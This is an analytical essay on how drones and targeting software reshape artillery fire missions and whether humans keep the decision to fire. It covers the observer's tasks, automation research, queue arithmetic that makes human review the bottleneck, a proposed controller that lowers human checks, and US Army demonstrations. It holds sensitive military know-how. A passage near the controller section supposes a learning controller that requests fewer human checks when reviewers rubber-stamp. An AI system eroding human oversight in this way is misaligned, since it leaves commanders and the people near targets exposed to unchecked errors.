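# Forward observers and drones in artillery: how the work is divided and whether humans keep the decision

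## How an artillery fire mission works and what a drone adds

Artillery consists of large guns and rocket launchers that fire explosive rounds over long distances. Most of it fires indirectly, which means the crew aims at a position on a map because hills, woods, buildings or distance keep it from seeing the target. Traditionally, a soldier called a forward observer finds a target from a place with a view, asks the guns to fire at it and reports where the rounds fall. Over the past decade, and on a very large scale since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, small drones have taken over much of the observation. Software has begun to recognise objects in the drones' video, work out where they are and write the report. Armies that use these tools generally say that a human still decides what to attack. How much the human actually decides depends on which of the observer's tasks the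 software does.

Guns can fire without an observer at places where a commander expects the enemy to be, but then nobody sees where the rounds land, and someone has to find out afterwards whether they had any effect. Sending an observer far forward is worth the risk because targets move and first rounds often fall wide. In the US Army's *FM 6-30*, an older field manual, the artillery team consists of the observer, who is its "eyes", a fire direction centre, which turns the observer's request into orders for the guns, and the firing unit. The push for speed is much older than the drone, as the manual already gives all three a standing duty to keep cutting the time a mission takes.

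### One mission, from sighting to assessment

Leitner (2023), in *Fire for effect*, described a typical mission from an exercise in Finland in November 2022. Specialist Chelsea Phillips, the observer, watches from a camouflaged post about a kilometre from where the shells land. She finds a target and gets its coordinates with a portable laser rangefinder, checks them and passes them to Second Lieutenant Hannah Slomkowski, the fire support officer. Slomkowski, whose job is to fit artillery fire to the plans of the troops it supports, confirms the coordinates with the gun battery by radio and calls for fire. Phillips then checks whether the rounds hit the intended target and reports back, and the team repeats the process if necessary.

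The training-range version leaves out several people whom Alexei Hoffman, a former US forward observer who later volunteered as a training adviser in Ukraine, included in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. The fire support officer checks the request against what friendly units are doing and the boundaries and restrictions in force. An airspace element, the staff who track aircraft, confirms that nothing is flying through the path between the guns and the target. A commander, or someone with the commander's delegated authority, approves the mission. The work was divided because no one soldier had all the information: the observer saw the target, the fire support officer knew the plan, and the airspace staff tracked the aircraft. Combining that information took minutes, but according to Hoffman there was time for this because a target that an observer spotted from a hilltop tended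 to stay put.

The approving commander varies. Under *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for all the American services, the commander of the joint force in the area has the authority to engage targets and may delegate it. In a Marine rifle company, the company commander is ultimately responsible for coordinating fire support and has specialists to help, according to *Fire Support Planning*, a U.S. Marine Corps course text for new officers.

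After approval, the fire direction centre calculates the data for the guns, the crews fire, and the observer watches the impact. The mission then moves to assessment, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide into an estimate of the damage, a judgement of how well the munitions worked, and a recommendation on whether to attack again. In an ordinary artillery mission, the observer's view of the impact is the first evidence for all three.

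The chain changes little with the weapon. Nunnery (2025), in *Forward observing, forward moving*, covered a rocket exercise in Estonia where two soldiers in a tower watched the impact area and talked to a fire support element on the ground, which radioed the launchers. Observers rarely work with rockets, First Lieutenant Jeremy Green said there, but the chain is the same. (Nunnery and Leitner were soldiers writing for the army's own website about training. They are good evidence of who does what, and no evidence of how the arrangement holds up when someone is shooting back.)

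### Three decisions that look like one

A fire mission contains three human decisions, and different people have usually made them, though they are often spoken of as a single "decision to fire."

Target determination is the judgement that an object is what it seems to be, that it is hostile and that an army may lawfully attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff split this judgement further. Combat identification means classifying a detected object as friend, enemy, neutral or unknown. Positive identification is based on observing and analysing the object's characteristics. Target validation means checking whether an attack would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force.

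A call for fire is a request for artillery fire that gives the target's location, a description of the target and the effect the observer wants. It reflects a decision that attacking the target now is worth the ammunition and the risk of revealing something to the enemy.

Clearance of fires means checking that no friendly troops, aircraft or protected places are in danger, then giving approval to fire. Hoffman uses the phrase for the whole chain from sighting to approval, but the narrower sense is more useful here because it separates checking the surroundings from judging the target.

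Suppose an observer is sure that a truck beside a barn is an enemy ammunition truck. She may still not call for fire, because a better target is coming up the road. If she does call, the mission may be refused because a friendly patrol has moved into the next field. The mission may also pass every check and go ahead when the truck actually belongs to the farmer. Clearance would not catch that mistake, because the people who check friendly positions and aircraft rely on the observer's description of the target.

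Traditionally, the observer made the first two decisions and only contributed to the third, though she applied criteria for a lawful and worthwhile target that commanders had set in advance, and in the Finnish exercise the officer, not the observer, put the call through to the battery. But the observer was normally the only person who could see the target, and commanders relied on her report. As Hoffman notes in his Modern War Institute article, the point of a qualified observer is that a commander can trust the report without sending someone else to look. For the third decision, clearance, the observer could supply her own position and whatever she saw near the target, but the rest came from people with other information. Similarly, American rules for air strikes allow a soldier to locate and mark a target for an aircraft, but not to authorise the pilot to release a weapon unless he is separately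 qualified as an attack controller.

The separation was never complete. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a single aircrew may in some cases perform every step, from finding a target to holding the authority to engage it. One person making all three decisions is therefore an old arrangement in aviation, though it is fairly new in artillery.

### Balloons, spotter planes and quadcopters

Gunners wanted a higher viewpoint long before there were aeroplanes. The French army put observers in a tethered balloon at the battle of Fleurus in 1794, and in September 1861, early in the American Civil War, the balloonist Thaddeus Lowe telegraphed corrections to Union gunners who could not see the Confederate troops they were firing at. By the First World War, balloon observers had telephones, and aeroplanes carried wireless sets that their crews used to send corrections in Morse code. Many of those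 crews could send but not receive, so batteries answered by laying out strips of cloth on the ground. In the Second World War, British artillery officers flew light aircraft over the front themselves, and the US Army did much the same with small Piper Cubs. In all these cases the observer still did the whole job, but from the air, where he was exposed to enemy fire.

Remotely piloted aircraft let observers watch from the air without flying themselves. Israel used small ones with television cameras over Lebanon in 1982. The US Army spent years developing its own drone, the Aquila, mainly to find and mark targets for artillery, but gave it up in the late 1980s after costs rose and it performed poorly in tests. During the Gulf War of 1991, the US Navy used Pioneer drones to watch where shells from its battleships fell. Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island had learned that shelling usually followed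 the sound of the drone's engine, and they tried to surrender to one.

These machines were scarce, needed trained crews and were in high demand. But from about 2013 anyone could buy a consumer quadcopter with a stable camera for roughly the price of a good laptop, and from 2014 volunteers in eastern Ukraine were using them to look for targets and correct fire. After 2022 they spread down to the smallest units on both sides.

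### What a drone changes at each step

The most obvious benefit of a drone is a better view. An observer on the ground can see only what is visible from a safe position. In Nunnery's account, Lieutenant Green wanted drones because his observers "won't always have a clear sight of the impact area", and a drone also spares them from getting too close to it. Hoffman, a former observer, makes the point more strongly, describing a drone as a sensor that the observer can move over a target and keep there.

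Drones change the task of locating a target relatively little, because observers already had good instruments. The rangefinder in the Estonian exercise fixed its own position from satellite signals and the stars, then calculated the position of the point its laser hit. A drone with an accurate satellite receiver does similar work faster and from a place no soldier could reach.

Drones have mixed benefits for identification. A drone can look from closer in, from above and for longer, but the observer now judges an image, which leaves out whatever the camera fails to capture. Many drones carry thermal cameras, which show heat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that twice a day, usually around dusk and dawn, the difference in temperature between two neighbouring objects can shrink until the contrast between them is gone. They advise caution in using thermal images as the only means of telling friend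 from enemy. Even a sharp image of a truck may not show whose it is. The observer may need to know where the truck came from, and the drone may not have been there to film that.

With drone video, the observer is no longer the only person who can determine the target. An observer with binoculars had to describe what he saw, and anyone further back had only that description. Video can go to several screens at once, so a fire support officer or commander can look for himself and may catch the observer's mistakes. But several people can also watch the same feed while each assumes that someone else is sure of the target.

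A drone also makes it easier to correct fire and assess the result, because it is often still overhead when the rounds land. The observer can immediately tell the gun crews how far off the rounds were or whether to stop.

A drone's video shows only what is under the camera, which leaves out nearly all the information needed for clearance. Hoffman's Modern War Institute article lists some of what lies outside the frame: the neighbouring battalion's plan, the aircraft that took off twenty minutes ago, the reconnaissance team that moved without reporting its new position, and the other artillery already firing into the next square of the map. The video also doesn't show which buildings are on a no-strike list. All of this information has to come from other sources.

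Drones make one part of clearance harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that shells and aircraft are most likely to get in each other's way at fairly low altitude, close to the guns and close to the target. Small drones fly in those places. US units keep aircraft and artillery apart by assigning heights and times through airspace staff at brigade and division. Hoffman argues that this method depends on air traffic being light enough to schedule, which is no longer the case in the lowest five hundred feet.

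Brigades still struggled to see through the full depth of their area despite an influx of new drones, according to observations from a US training centre in Germany published on the military media service DVIDS. The proposed remedy was to send fire support specialists further forward, roughly as armies did before drones.

Still, one person can do several of these jobs. In the summer of 2023 Hoffman watched two Ukrainian soldiers behind a damaged school in Zaporizhzhia run a mission in ninety seconds. One flew the drone. The other, the navigator, followed the video on one screen and friendly positions on a second, talked to the guns by radio, confirmed that no friendly troops were near the target, passed a correction and watched the round land. US manuals have no name for the navigator's job. The ninety-second figure is weak evidence because it comes from one man's recollection of one mission.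 The second screen matters more, because the navigator relied on a system separate from the drone to see where his own side was, and that system could show only what other units had reported.

### Teaming, loops and the ladder of arrangements

Human-machine teaming is an arrangement in which people and machines each do part of a task and depend on each other's output. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, divide it into four elements: the humans, the machines, the interactions between them, and the interfaces, which are the displays and controls they use to interact. They include software with no physical body as well as robots, and they are right that most teaming in a modern headquarters involves such software. They are also advocates who urge the Pentagon to adopt these systems faster. In their definition, the machine has "a degree of agency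 to make determinations". A program that labels a shape as a tank meets this definition, but a quadcopter that only carries a camera barely does, because it determines nothing about the target.

Two further terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing is attacked until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. Neither term describes how well the person understands the situation. A soldier who presses "accept" after a glance is in the loop just as much as one who has studied the target for ten minutes. A supervisor on the loop has only nominal power to stop an attack without enough time and information to notice that something is wrong.

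Because the loop terms are this coarse, it helps to sort the arrangements by what happens to each of the three decisions.

| Arrangement | Target determination | Call for fire | Clearance of fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone as camera | A person, from the video | A person | People with friendly and airspace information |
| Software that marks objects | A person, starting from the software's label | A person | The same people |
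| Software that drafts the request | A person, in accepting or rejecting the draft | Software writes it, a person releases it | People, with some checks perhaps automatic |
| Drone that completes an attack a person chose | A person, before the last part of the flight | Not needed, since the drone is itself the weapon | People, before the drone commits |
| Drone that chooses | Software, within limits people set beforehand | Not needed | People, in advance, for an area and a period |

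With the drone as camera, all the judgement stays where it was and only the viewpoint moves.

Aided target recognition software labels probable military objects in an image for a person to judge. Nurkin and Siegel give the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that detects, tags and traces objects in imagery and other intelligence. They describe its benefit as helping analysts choose where to look. But an analyst who looks mainly where the software points will seldom find what it missed, and will see each object already labelled.

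In the next arrangement, as in the US Army's Project Shrike, software writes the call for fire from what the drone sees, and a soldier accepts or rejects it. Formally the soldier still makes the first two decisions, but in practice makes both with one press of a button, checking a conclusion instead of reaching one. How much checking happens depends on what the request contains, which checks run automatically and where the human sits in the process. Hoffman, in the Modern War Institute article, treats these as questions of doctrine, though they look like design choices.

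When the drone is itself the weapon, there are no guns and no call for fire. In terminal guidance, as the term is now used for small drones, a person picks the target and software keeps the drone on it through the last part of the flight, when jamming or terrain may cut the radio link. (American doctrine uses the term more broadly, for any guidance of a weapon on its final approach.) The person is in the loop when choosing the target, but remains on the loop afterwards only if the link survives and the drone can still turn away. If a civilian steps into view in those last seconds, the attack continues unless someone can call it off.

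A drone is an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. If a supervisor watches it and can stop it, there is a human on the loop. Otherwise, people make all their decisions before a particular target comes into view, by specifying what kind of target may be attacked, in what area and during what period.

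## What models of shared work predict about speed and control

The person's job depends on which of the three decisions they make, but it also changes when the rest of the mission speeds up. Psychologists and engineers have studied this change for decades, mostly in cockpits, chemical plants and control rooms. Their models suggest that when machines get faster at their share of a job, people start to see the human share as the obstacle, even if they think human judgement matters as much as before.

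### Four kinds of work

Researchers long placed automation on a single scale of ten levels. At the bottom a person does everything, and at the top the machine acts and ignores the person. At level five the machine carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to stop it. (These are close to a human in the loop and a human on the loop.)

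Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The level of automation can vary separately for each, so a machine may do nearly all of one and none of another. The arrangements from the previous section fit their scheme roughly as follows.

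| Arrangement | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone as camera | Person steers, drone films | Person | Person | Gun crews |
| Software that marks objects | Person steers, drone films | Software labels, person interprets | Person | Gun crews |
| Software that drafts the request | Drone films, often with less steering | Software identifies and locates, person checks | Software proposes, person accepts or rejects | Software passes on the request, gun crews fire |
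| Drone that completes an attack a person chose | Person steers, drone films | Person picks out the target, software tracks it | Person, before the last part of the flight | Software flies the last part |
| Drone that chooses | Software | Software | Software, within limits people set beforehand | Software |

Once the four kinds of work are considered separately, it makes little sense to rank the arrangements from least to most autonomous. A drone with terminal guidance automates much of the acting and almost none of the deciding. Software that drafts a call for fire automates the analysis and part of the deciding, but soldiers still load and fire the guns.

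Parasuraman and his co-authors were fairly comfortable automating the first two kinds of work if the machine is reliable, but more cautious about automating decisions when a mistake would have serious consequences. Armies promise a similar division, in which software finds and sorts targets and a human decides. But target determination is largely analysis, so if software does the analysis, the person may be deciding what to do about a "hostile vehicle" without having established that it is one. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, similarly warns that a system that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may still lead people further down the chain to use force.

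The scheme is better for classifying arrangements than for predicting how people will behave in them. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions often don't match real-life observations.

### What the machine leaves to the person

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that when designers automate everything they can, people are left with watching the machine and an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. In a fire mission, those tasks are likely to involve answering the difficult questions, such as whose truck it is or whether the family has left the house next to it.

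Bainbridge's more troubling argument is that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". A designer installs the computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account, then asks a person to make sure it decides correctly. The person cannot follow the computer's steps as they happen, so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree.

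How well a person can check the software's decisions depends on the task. A soldier can compare the label "tank" with the picture by eye in a few seconds, without retracing the software's steps, but she can't check a list matching two hundred targets to forty guns that way. A human check is therefore worth more for identifying a clearly visible object than for choosing which gun should fire at it first. Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. In artillery, that would mean giving up some of the speed the software was bought to provide.

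She also pointed out that operators need time to build up a picture of the plant's state. Some came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to do this. Someone who has to act without that preparation acts on minimal information. An observer who has watched a road all morning has had that preparation, but a reviewer who opens a drafted request may have only an image, a label and a position on a map.

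Skills also fade when people don't use them, though this problem develops more slowly. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Observers who learned to identify vehicles unaided may be good at catching a recogniser's mistakes, but it is much less clear that soldiers who have only ever checked its labels will be.

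Her paper is mostly argument, with short reports of other people's studies, and none of it concerns weapons. In one of those studies, which bears directly on speed, operators with a computer aid performed worse than operators without one because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

### The part of the mission that does not shrink

Take an illustrative mission of twenty minutes. Two of them are human judgement, and the other eighteen go on searching, locating, sending messages and calculating. Now suppose machines do those eighteen minutes of work ten times faster:

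2 + (18 ÷ 10) = 3.8 minutes

The mission is a little over five times faster, although the machines sped up tenfold. If they become a hundred times faster than the original process, the total is 2.18 minutes. No machine speed can bring it below two. (Computer designers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.)

Human judgement took up a tenth of the old mission and takes up more than half of the new one. Halving it would have saved one minute out of 20 in the old mission, too little to argue over, but would save one minute out of 3.8 in the new one. Doubling the speed of the machines again would save only 54 seconds. A staff officer who is ordered to cut the time further and looks for the largest remaining item will therefore find that it is human judgement.

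The calculation overstates how much time machines can save, because crews still have to load and shells still have to fly, so some of the eighteen minutes can't shrink much. It also assumes that two minutes of judgement are equally useful in both missions, which is doubtful. In the slow mission, the observer could keep watching the target while others did their part, and so might base the decision on nearly twenty minutes of watching. In the fast mission, the observer has less than four. To be equally well informed, the observer would probably need more than two minutes to decide, despite the pressure to take less.

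### A queue in front of the reviewer

The discussion so far has assumed a single target. Software that scans many video feeds or satellite images can propose targets faster than anyone can look at them. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff call this the "human bottleneck" in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a conference paper from the US Army War College. They expect that a scan of a wide area near an enemy base could yield up to thousands of possible targets within seconds, which would then have to wait for analysts.

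The way such a queue grows is not intuitive. Suppose, again for illustration, that one reviewer clears two proposals a minute on average, so that a typical look takes thirty seconds. Proposals arrive at random moments, and some take much longer to review than others. Under the standard assumptions for a queue of this kind, the average time from a proposal's arrival to the reviewer's verdict is

1 ÷ (proposals cleared per minute − proposals arriving per minute)

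| Proposals arriving per minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a verdict | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 1.95 | 97.5% | 20 minutes | 39 |

A reviewer who takes thirty seconds per proposal can, on average, keep up with 1.95 proposals a minute, but a proposal then spends twenty minutes in the system, as long as the entire old mission took. This happens because proposals arrive unevenly. A line forms when several arrive together, and the reviewer can't save idle time for later when none arrive. The closer the reviewer is to full load, the fewer gaps there are in which to catch up. At two or more proposals a minute, the line has no stable length and tends to grow.

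These are long-run averages, and a reviewer starting with an empty screen would work at that load for many hours before the average delay reached twenty minutes. Real reviews probably vary less in length than the formula assumes, which would shorten the delay, but even if every review took exactly thirty seconds, the average at 1.95 proposals a minute would be about ten minutes. Delays would grow if proposals arrived in bunches, as they probably do more often than the formula assumes. If a satellite pass delivered a thousand proposals at once, one reviewer would need more than eight hours to review them, and many of the vehicles would have moved by then.

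A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average delay from twenty minutes to about forty seconds. But an army would have to find a trained reviewer with the authority to approve for every busy post. Reducing the proposals to 1.5 a minute would cut the average delay to two minutes, but this requires making the software stricter about what it reports, so it would miss more real targets.

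The third way is for the reviewer to spend less time on each proposal. If the average look falls from thirty seconds to twenty-four, the average time to a verdict drops from twenty minutes to less than two. Reviewers can make this change without spending money or asking permission, and it leaves almost no trace, since a log will normally show an approval either way. The fourth is to let some proposals skip the check. Letting a quarter of them skip the reviewer has nearly the same effect as shortening the look by six seconds. If the reviewer's check is the only one, those targets no longer have a human in the loop. If other checks follow, the army must decide which ones it can do without, which is the question Lowrance and his co-authors set out to answer.

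### A controller that sets the number of checks

Lowrance and colleagues start from the American sequence for targets that turn up during an operation: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They would use software to find and follow objects, match each target with a weapon, and estimate whether the attack would endanger friendly troops or civilians. They argue that the process would sometimes be too slow and too cautious if a person had to verify the output at every stage. So they propose a program, called a controller, that sets how many of those outputs a person must verify for each target.

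The controller's two inputs are the recognition software's confidence in its label and the commander's tolerance for risk, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The commander sets the risk tolerance with something like a volume knob, and might turn it down in a dense city full of civilians, and up in open country or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

The output is one of three levels of human involvement. At the maximum level, a person verifies every stage, while at the minimum, software runs every stage except the last. The moderate level works like the minimum, but a person must check the software's work if either its confidence or its assessment of the danger to others fails to meet a strict threshold. At all three levels, a person in the headquarters, such as a targeting officer, makes the final decision to authorise the mission.

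The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. This avoids sharp cut-offs, such as a line at 70 that would treat confidences of 69 and 71 quite differently. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate". Each of the four resulting combinations has a rule with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller multiplies each rule's weight by its output, which is 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum, and adds up the results.

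| Software's confidence | Commander's tolerance | Weight | Human involvement | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 | Moderate (0.5) | 0.125 |
| High | Moderate | 0.25 | Minimum (0), assumed | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 0.25 | Maximum (1), assumed | 0.25 |
| High | Low | 0.25 | Moderate (0.5), assumed | 0.125 |

The total is 0.5, so this target gets moderate involvement, the level for totals from 0.25 to 0.75. The first output comes from the paper's worked example and the other three are assumptions, but the result hardly depends on those assumptions. As long as higher confidence or higher tolerance never adds checks, the total stays between 0.25 and 0.75. A confidence of 66 would probably not pass a strict threshold, so a person would presumably inspect this label.

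Suppose the commander raises the tolerance setting from 33 to 66 while the picture and the software's confidence stay the same. If the rules call for minimum human involvement both at high confidence with moderate tolerance and at moderate confidence with high tolerance, the total falls to 0.125 and every human check except the last disappears. With more cautious rules, the total would be 0.375 and human involvement would stay moderate. There may be good reasons to accept the risk of fewer checks when troops are about to be overrun, but the checks are removed without any new information about the object on the screen.

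The confidence score is the weaker of the two inputs. Lowrance and his co-authors treat it as something like the probability that the label is right, but they acknowledge that this breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a recogniser trained on exposed vehicles in summer meets half-hidden ones in winter. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and argues that targeting software moved to a new setting will give confident but wrong answers, and that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice in time. If so, the controller would remove checks in some of the cases that need them most. In *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues also doubted that an accuracy or confidence figure alone would be enough for people making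 critical decisions.

A high score also doesn't show which side a tank belongs to. It may be a sound estimate that the object is a T-72, but Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s. The controller does nothing about targets that the software missed, because they have no score. The paper proposes that analysts spot-check the raw images without hints from the software, which is sensible but takes more of their time.

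### Can one last check carry the weight?

Lowrance and his co-authors are comfortable removing earlier checks partly because the final one is always there. But without the earlier checks, the final one has to catch a larger share of the errors to let the same number through. Suppose a hundred of the software's proposals are wrong. If two people check each proposal in turn, and each catches 80% of the errors that reach them, four wrong proposals get through. If only the last person checks, twenty get through. To match the pair, that person would have to catch 96%.

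These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well the pair would do, because two people who see the same image with the same label tend to make the same mistakes. A first checker who merely agrees with the software adds little. Even so, without earlier reviewers, the final officer would have to get better at the job as it got harder. The queue would be longer because it would include bad proposals that those reviewers would have thrown out. The officer would also have to judge what the object is, whether attacking it is lawful and worthwhile, and whether the surroundings are clear, after software had prepared all three answers. An officer with a live view of the target and time to look around it could perhaps do that, but one with a still image and a summary would mostly be approving the software's account of the situation. A later section covers experiments on how often people catch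 such errors in practice.

To prevent a backlog at the final step, the paper suggests authorizing several officers to approve targets and letting a busy headquarters pass targets to another that shares its area. This is the best of the remedies for reducing the queue because it adds people without changing how long each review takes. However, the officer who receives the extra targets may know less about the situation around them.

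The controller also doesn't account for how busy anyone is. Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment in which the computer took over decisions when enough tasks were waiting for the operator, with a higher limit if an autopilot was already helping. Workload would be easy to add to the War College design, which the paper describes as able to take more inputs. But a target would then get less human attention because other targets appeared at the same time, which would be hard to justify to people near it.

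Lowrance and his co-authors presented the design at a conference in Orlando in 2022 and reported no experiments with it. They left to future work whether it would speed up targeting safely and whether the knob would make commanders trust the software more. It is unclear whether anyone has tested it since. A 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense proposed a similar scheme called SYNTHComm, in which mission priorities and acceptable risk determine how strongly an AI agent expresses different kinds of behaviour.

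One idea proposed for later development looks risky. The controller could learn its own policy, with rewards and penalties that depend on whether a human had to correct its past decisions. If tired reviewers approve nearly everything, they will make few corrections, and the controller would learn to request fewer checks.

### Control before the moment of attack

Van Diggelen and his co-authors, at TNO, reject the assumption in all of these calculations that the human's contribution comes after the target has appeared. They use the phrase "meaningful human control" for an arrangement in which people make all the decisions that affect human values, such as life and safety, and have what they need to make them, including enough time and knowledge of the situation. They argue that if a designer gives someone a decision without those, the person was never in control and merely takes the blame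 when the system fails.

People can exercise this control in real time or beforehand. Deciding beforehand gives them time to think and consult a lawyer, which they may not have in real time, but they have to guess at the circumstances. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. In one of their examples, people set a rule before a surveillance flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians. The drone follows the rule, so nobody has to approve each turn. In a variant, software only recognises that a situation has become morally sensitive and hands the decision to a person.

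The advice helps with some parts of a fire mission more than others. A commander can decide in the morning which kinds of target are worth the ammunition, so much of the judgement behind a call for fire can be made early. Part of the clearance can also be done early, because staff already enter no-fire areas and airspace restrictions into AFATDS, the US Army's fire mission software, which can check each mission against them. But restrictions set in advance go out of date, and someone has to know when they have. Lowrance and his co-authors note that leaders typically still confirm with the airspace staff before authorising a mission, probably because they doubt that the system has the latest information.

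Target determination is the hardest of the three to settle in advance. A commander can decide in the morning that ammunition trucks are worth attacking, but nobody can decide then whether the truck that stops beside the barn at noon will be an ammunition truck or the farmer's. In the illustrative mission, settling half of the two minutes in advance would cut the total from 3.8 minutes to 2.8. The minute that remains would consist largely of this judgement, which is the part to protect.

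The TNO paper also recognises that control exercised in advance can become very weak. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it at a particular ship. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship follows a vaguer instruction. If a vessel is under orders to "neutralise" whatever it classifies as a threat, it is hard to say that people decided on the target at all. The paper sets no sharp boundary between these cases and leaves the matter to expert judgement, though it would restrict autonomous operation to settings where mistakes are unlikely. Its example is the Goalkeeper, a naval gun that fires by itself, but only in open water and at fast incoming missiles.

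To illustrate their approach, they describe a small trial from an exploratory project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. The trial gave soldiers a feel for working with robots and collected their early reactions. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission alongside unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several said that human control mattered to them but should not mean approving many of the robot's actions. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. A trial with eight people and no weapons can't settle much, and it recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had, which may differ from how much they had. But their complaint about constant approvals fits the queue model, because each extra request takes attention from the next one.

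An army could build in time for review and still keep most of the speed gain. In the illustrative mission, machines cut a little over sixteen minutes from the original twenty. If the reviewer got one of those minutes back to check a second camera angle or look at where the truck came from, the mission would take 4.8 minutes, which is still more than four times as fast as the original.

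## What army demonstrations and exercises have shown

To budget time for a real mission, an army would need to know how long the software takes, how long the person takes and how often each is wrong. Since 2025 the US Army has shown much of this software to reporters and visiting commanders, but most of the results it has published are about speed. These claims nearly always come from people who built the software, ran the event or served in the unit taking part.

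### Accepting or rejecting a draft

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Project Shrike, the software that drafts calls for fire, with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. On 28 July 2025 infantry and artillery soldiers of the Pennsylvania National Guard demonstrated it to the Guard's own leaders. Mueller (2025), in *AI, drones help Soldiers speed up artillery missions*, described how it works. The software searches live video from a small commercial drone, identifies possible targets, works out where they are and recommends a "firing solution", which a soldier at a touchscreen accepts or rejects. (Gunners normally use that phrase for the settings of the guns, but the task Mueller describes is mostly the observer's request.)

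Mueller writes that soldiers can now call for fire "in seconds instead of minutes", but gives no timings. He compares this with an observer who uses a rangefinder, GPS, compass, map and protractor, then reads everything out over the radio. The observers in the Finnish and Estonian exercises already had instruments that gave them a target's coordinates, so the time saved over good existing equipment is probably smaller. The claim also covers only the request, not the time needed afterwards to clear the fire, load the guns and wait for the shells to land.

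Shrike works with several makes of drone, but only those that transmit the data it needs to calculate a target's location. Manufacturers format this data differently, and Chad Hershberger, an engineer on the project, said his team checks each feed and writes adapters where necessary. The soldier at the touchscreen can't see that a drone has misreported the direction of its camera, even if she can see whether the highlighted object looks like a truck. At a distance of one kilometre, an error of five degrees shifts the calculated location by nearly ninety metres.

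Project Talon applies the same idea in a headquarters. During an exercise in March 2026, soldiers of the 41st Field Artillery Brigade used software that analyses data from many sources and recommends targets. In *AI on the Frontline*, a video report for the brigade's parent headquarters, V Corps, Blanco (2026) claimed that the software would "drastically shorten" the time from sensor to shooter, but gave no figure. He also wrote that the training programme ensures that a soldier always makes the final decision, though training is a weaker safeguard than software that cannot proceed without approval.

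Major Jeffrey Wilson, a V Corps analyst, was more cautious. He told Blanco (2026), in *The Brain of the Battlefield*, that AI tools need inputs, definitions and data that match how the unit really works, and that without them the outputs may be "inconsistent or not actionable". Inconsistency is a particular problem for reviewers, who can more easily learn when to distrust a tool if it always fails in the same way.

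During African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, soldiers used Palantir software to sort battlefield data and help choose targets. They worked from an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the firing range. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) that one decision "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier and now took three minutes. A human approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

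That would make the process forty to sixty times as fast. CBS had reporters at the exercise, which is better than a press release, but the three minutes are the officer's figure and the two or three hours are his estimate. Even if both are right, the software can't be credited with the whole improvement, because radios, procedures and staff training may also have changed in five years, and soldiers usually do well at a drill they have prepared for. No one reported how much of the three minutes the approver had. If it was two, as in the illustrative mission, human judgement already took up two-thirds of the time.

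Leonguerrero also said that there are already systems that can save more time by deciding without a human in the loop. The time budget suggests that people will start to think about saving time this way once everything else is fast. Another officer at the exercise told CBS that he would never be comfortable handing over such a decision.

### One tank, and everyone knew where it was

The most informative account of recognition software in these trials comes from a November 2025 press call, because reporters could ask questions. The 4th Infantry Division was testing Next Generation Command and Control, a programme to replace the Army's separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with shared data and common applications. According to the U.S. Army's transcript, *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a drone at Fort Carson in Colorado sent back video, software labelled an object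 in it as a tank, and the label generated a mission for a platoon of three guns. Soldiers still looked at the target before anyone decided to fire.

The "tank" was an old vehicle that the Army uses for target practice. The team had spent the previous week training the software to label such wrecks as tanks, and Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, said they more or less knew where it was. When a reporter asked how much faster the software made them, Ellis said they were faster but he had no measurement. The trial showed that a label could travel through the network and start a mission, but not how often the software would mistake a tractor for a tank.

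The exercise also avoided much of the work of clearance, because the division controlled both the range and the airspace above it. The division left the harder problem of keeping shells and aircraft apart for its next event. Adding difficulties gradually made sense, since the exercise had used one gun and one observer a few weeks earlier, but its mission times are little evidence of how long missions would take on a battlefield where other units are flying and firing.

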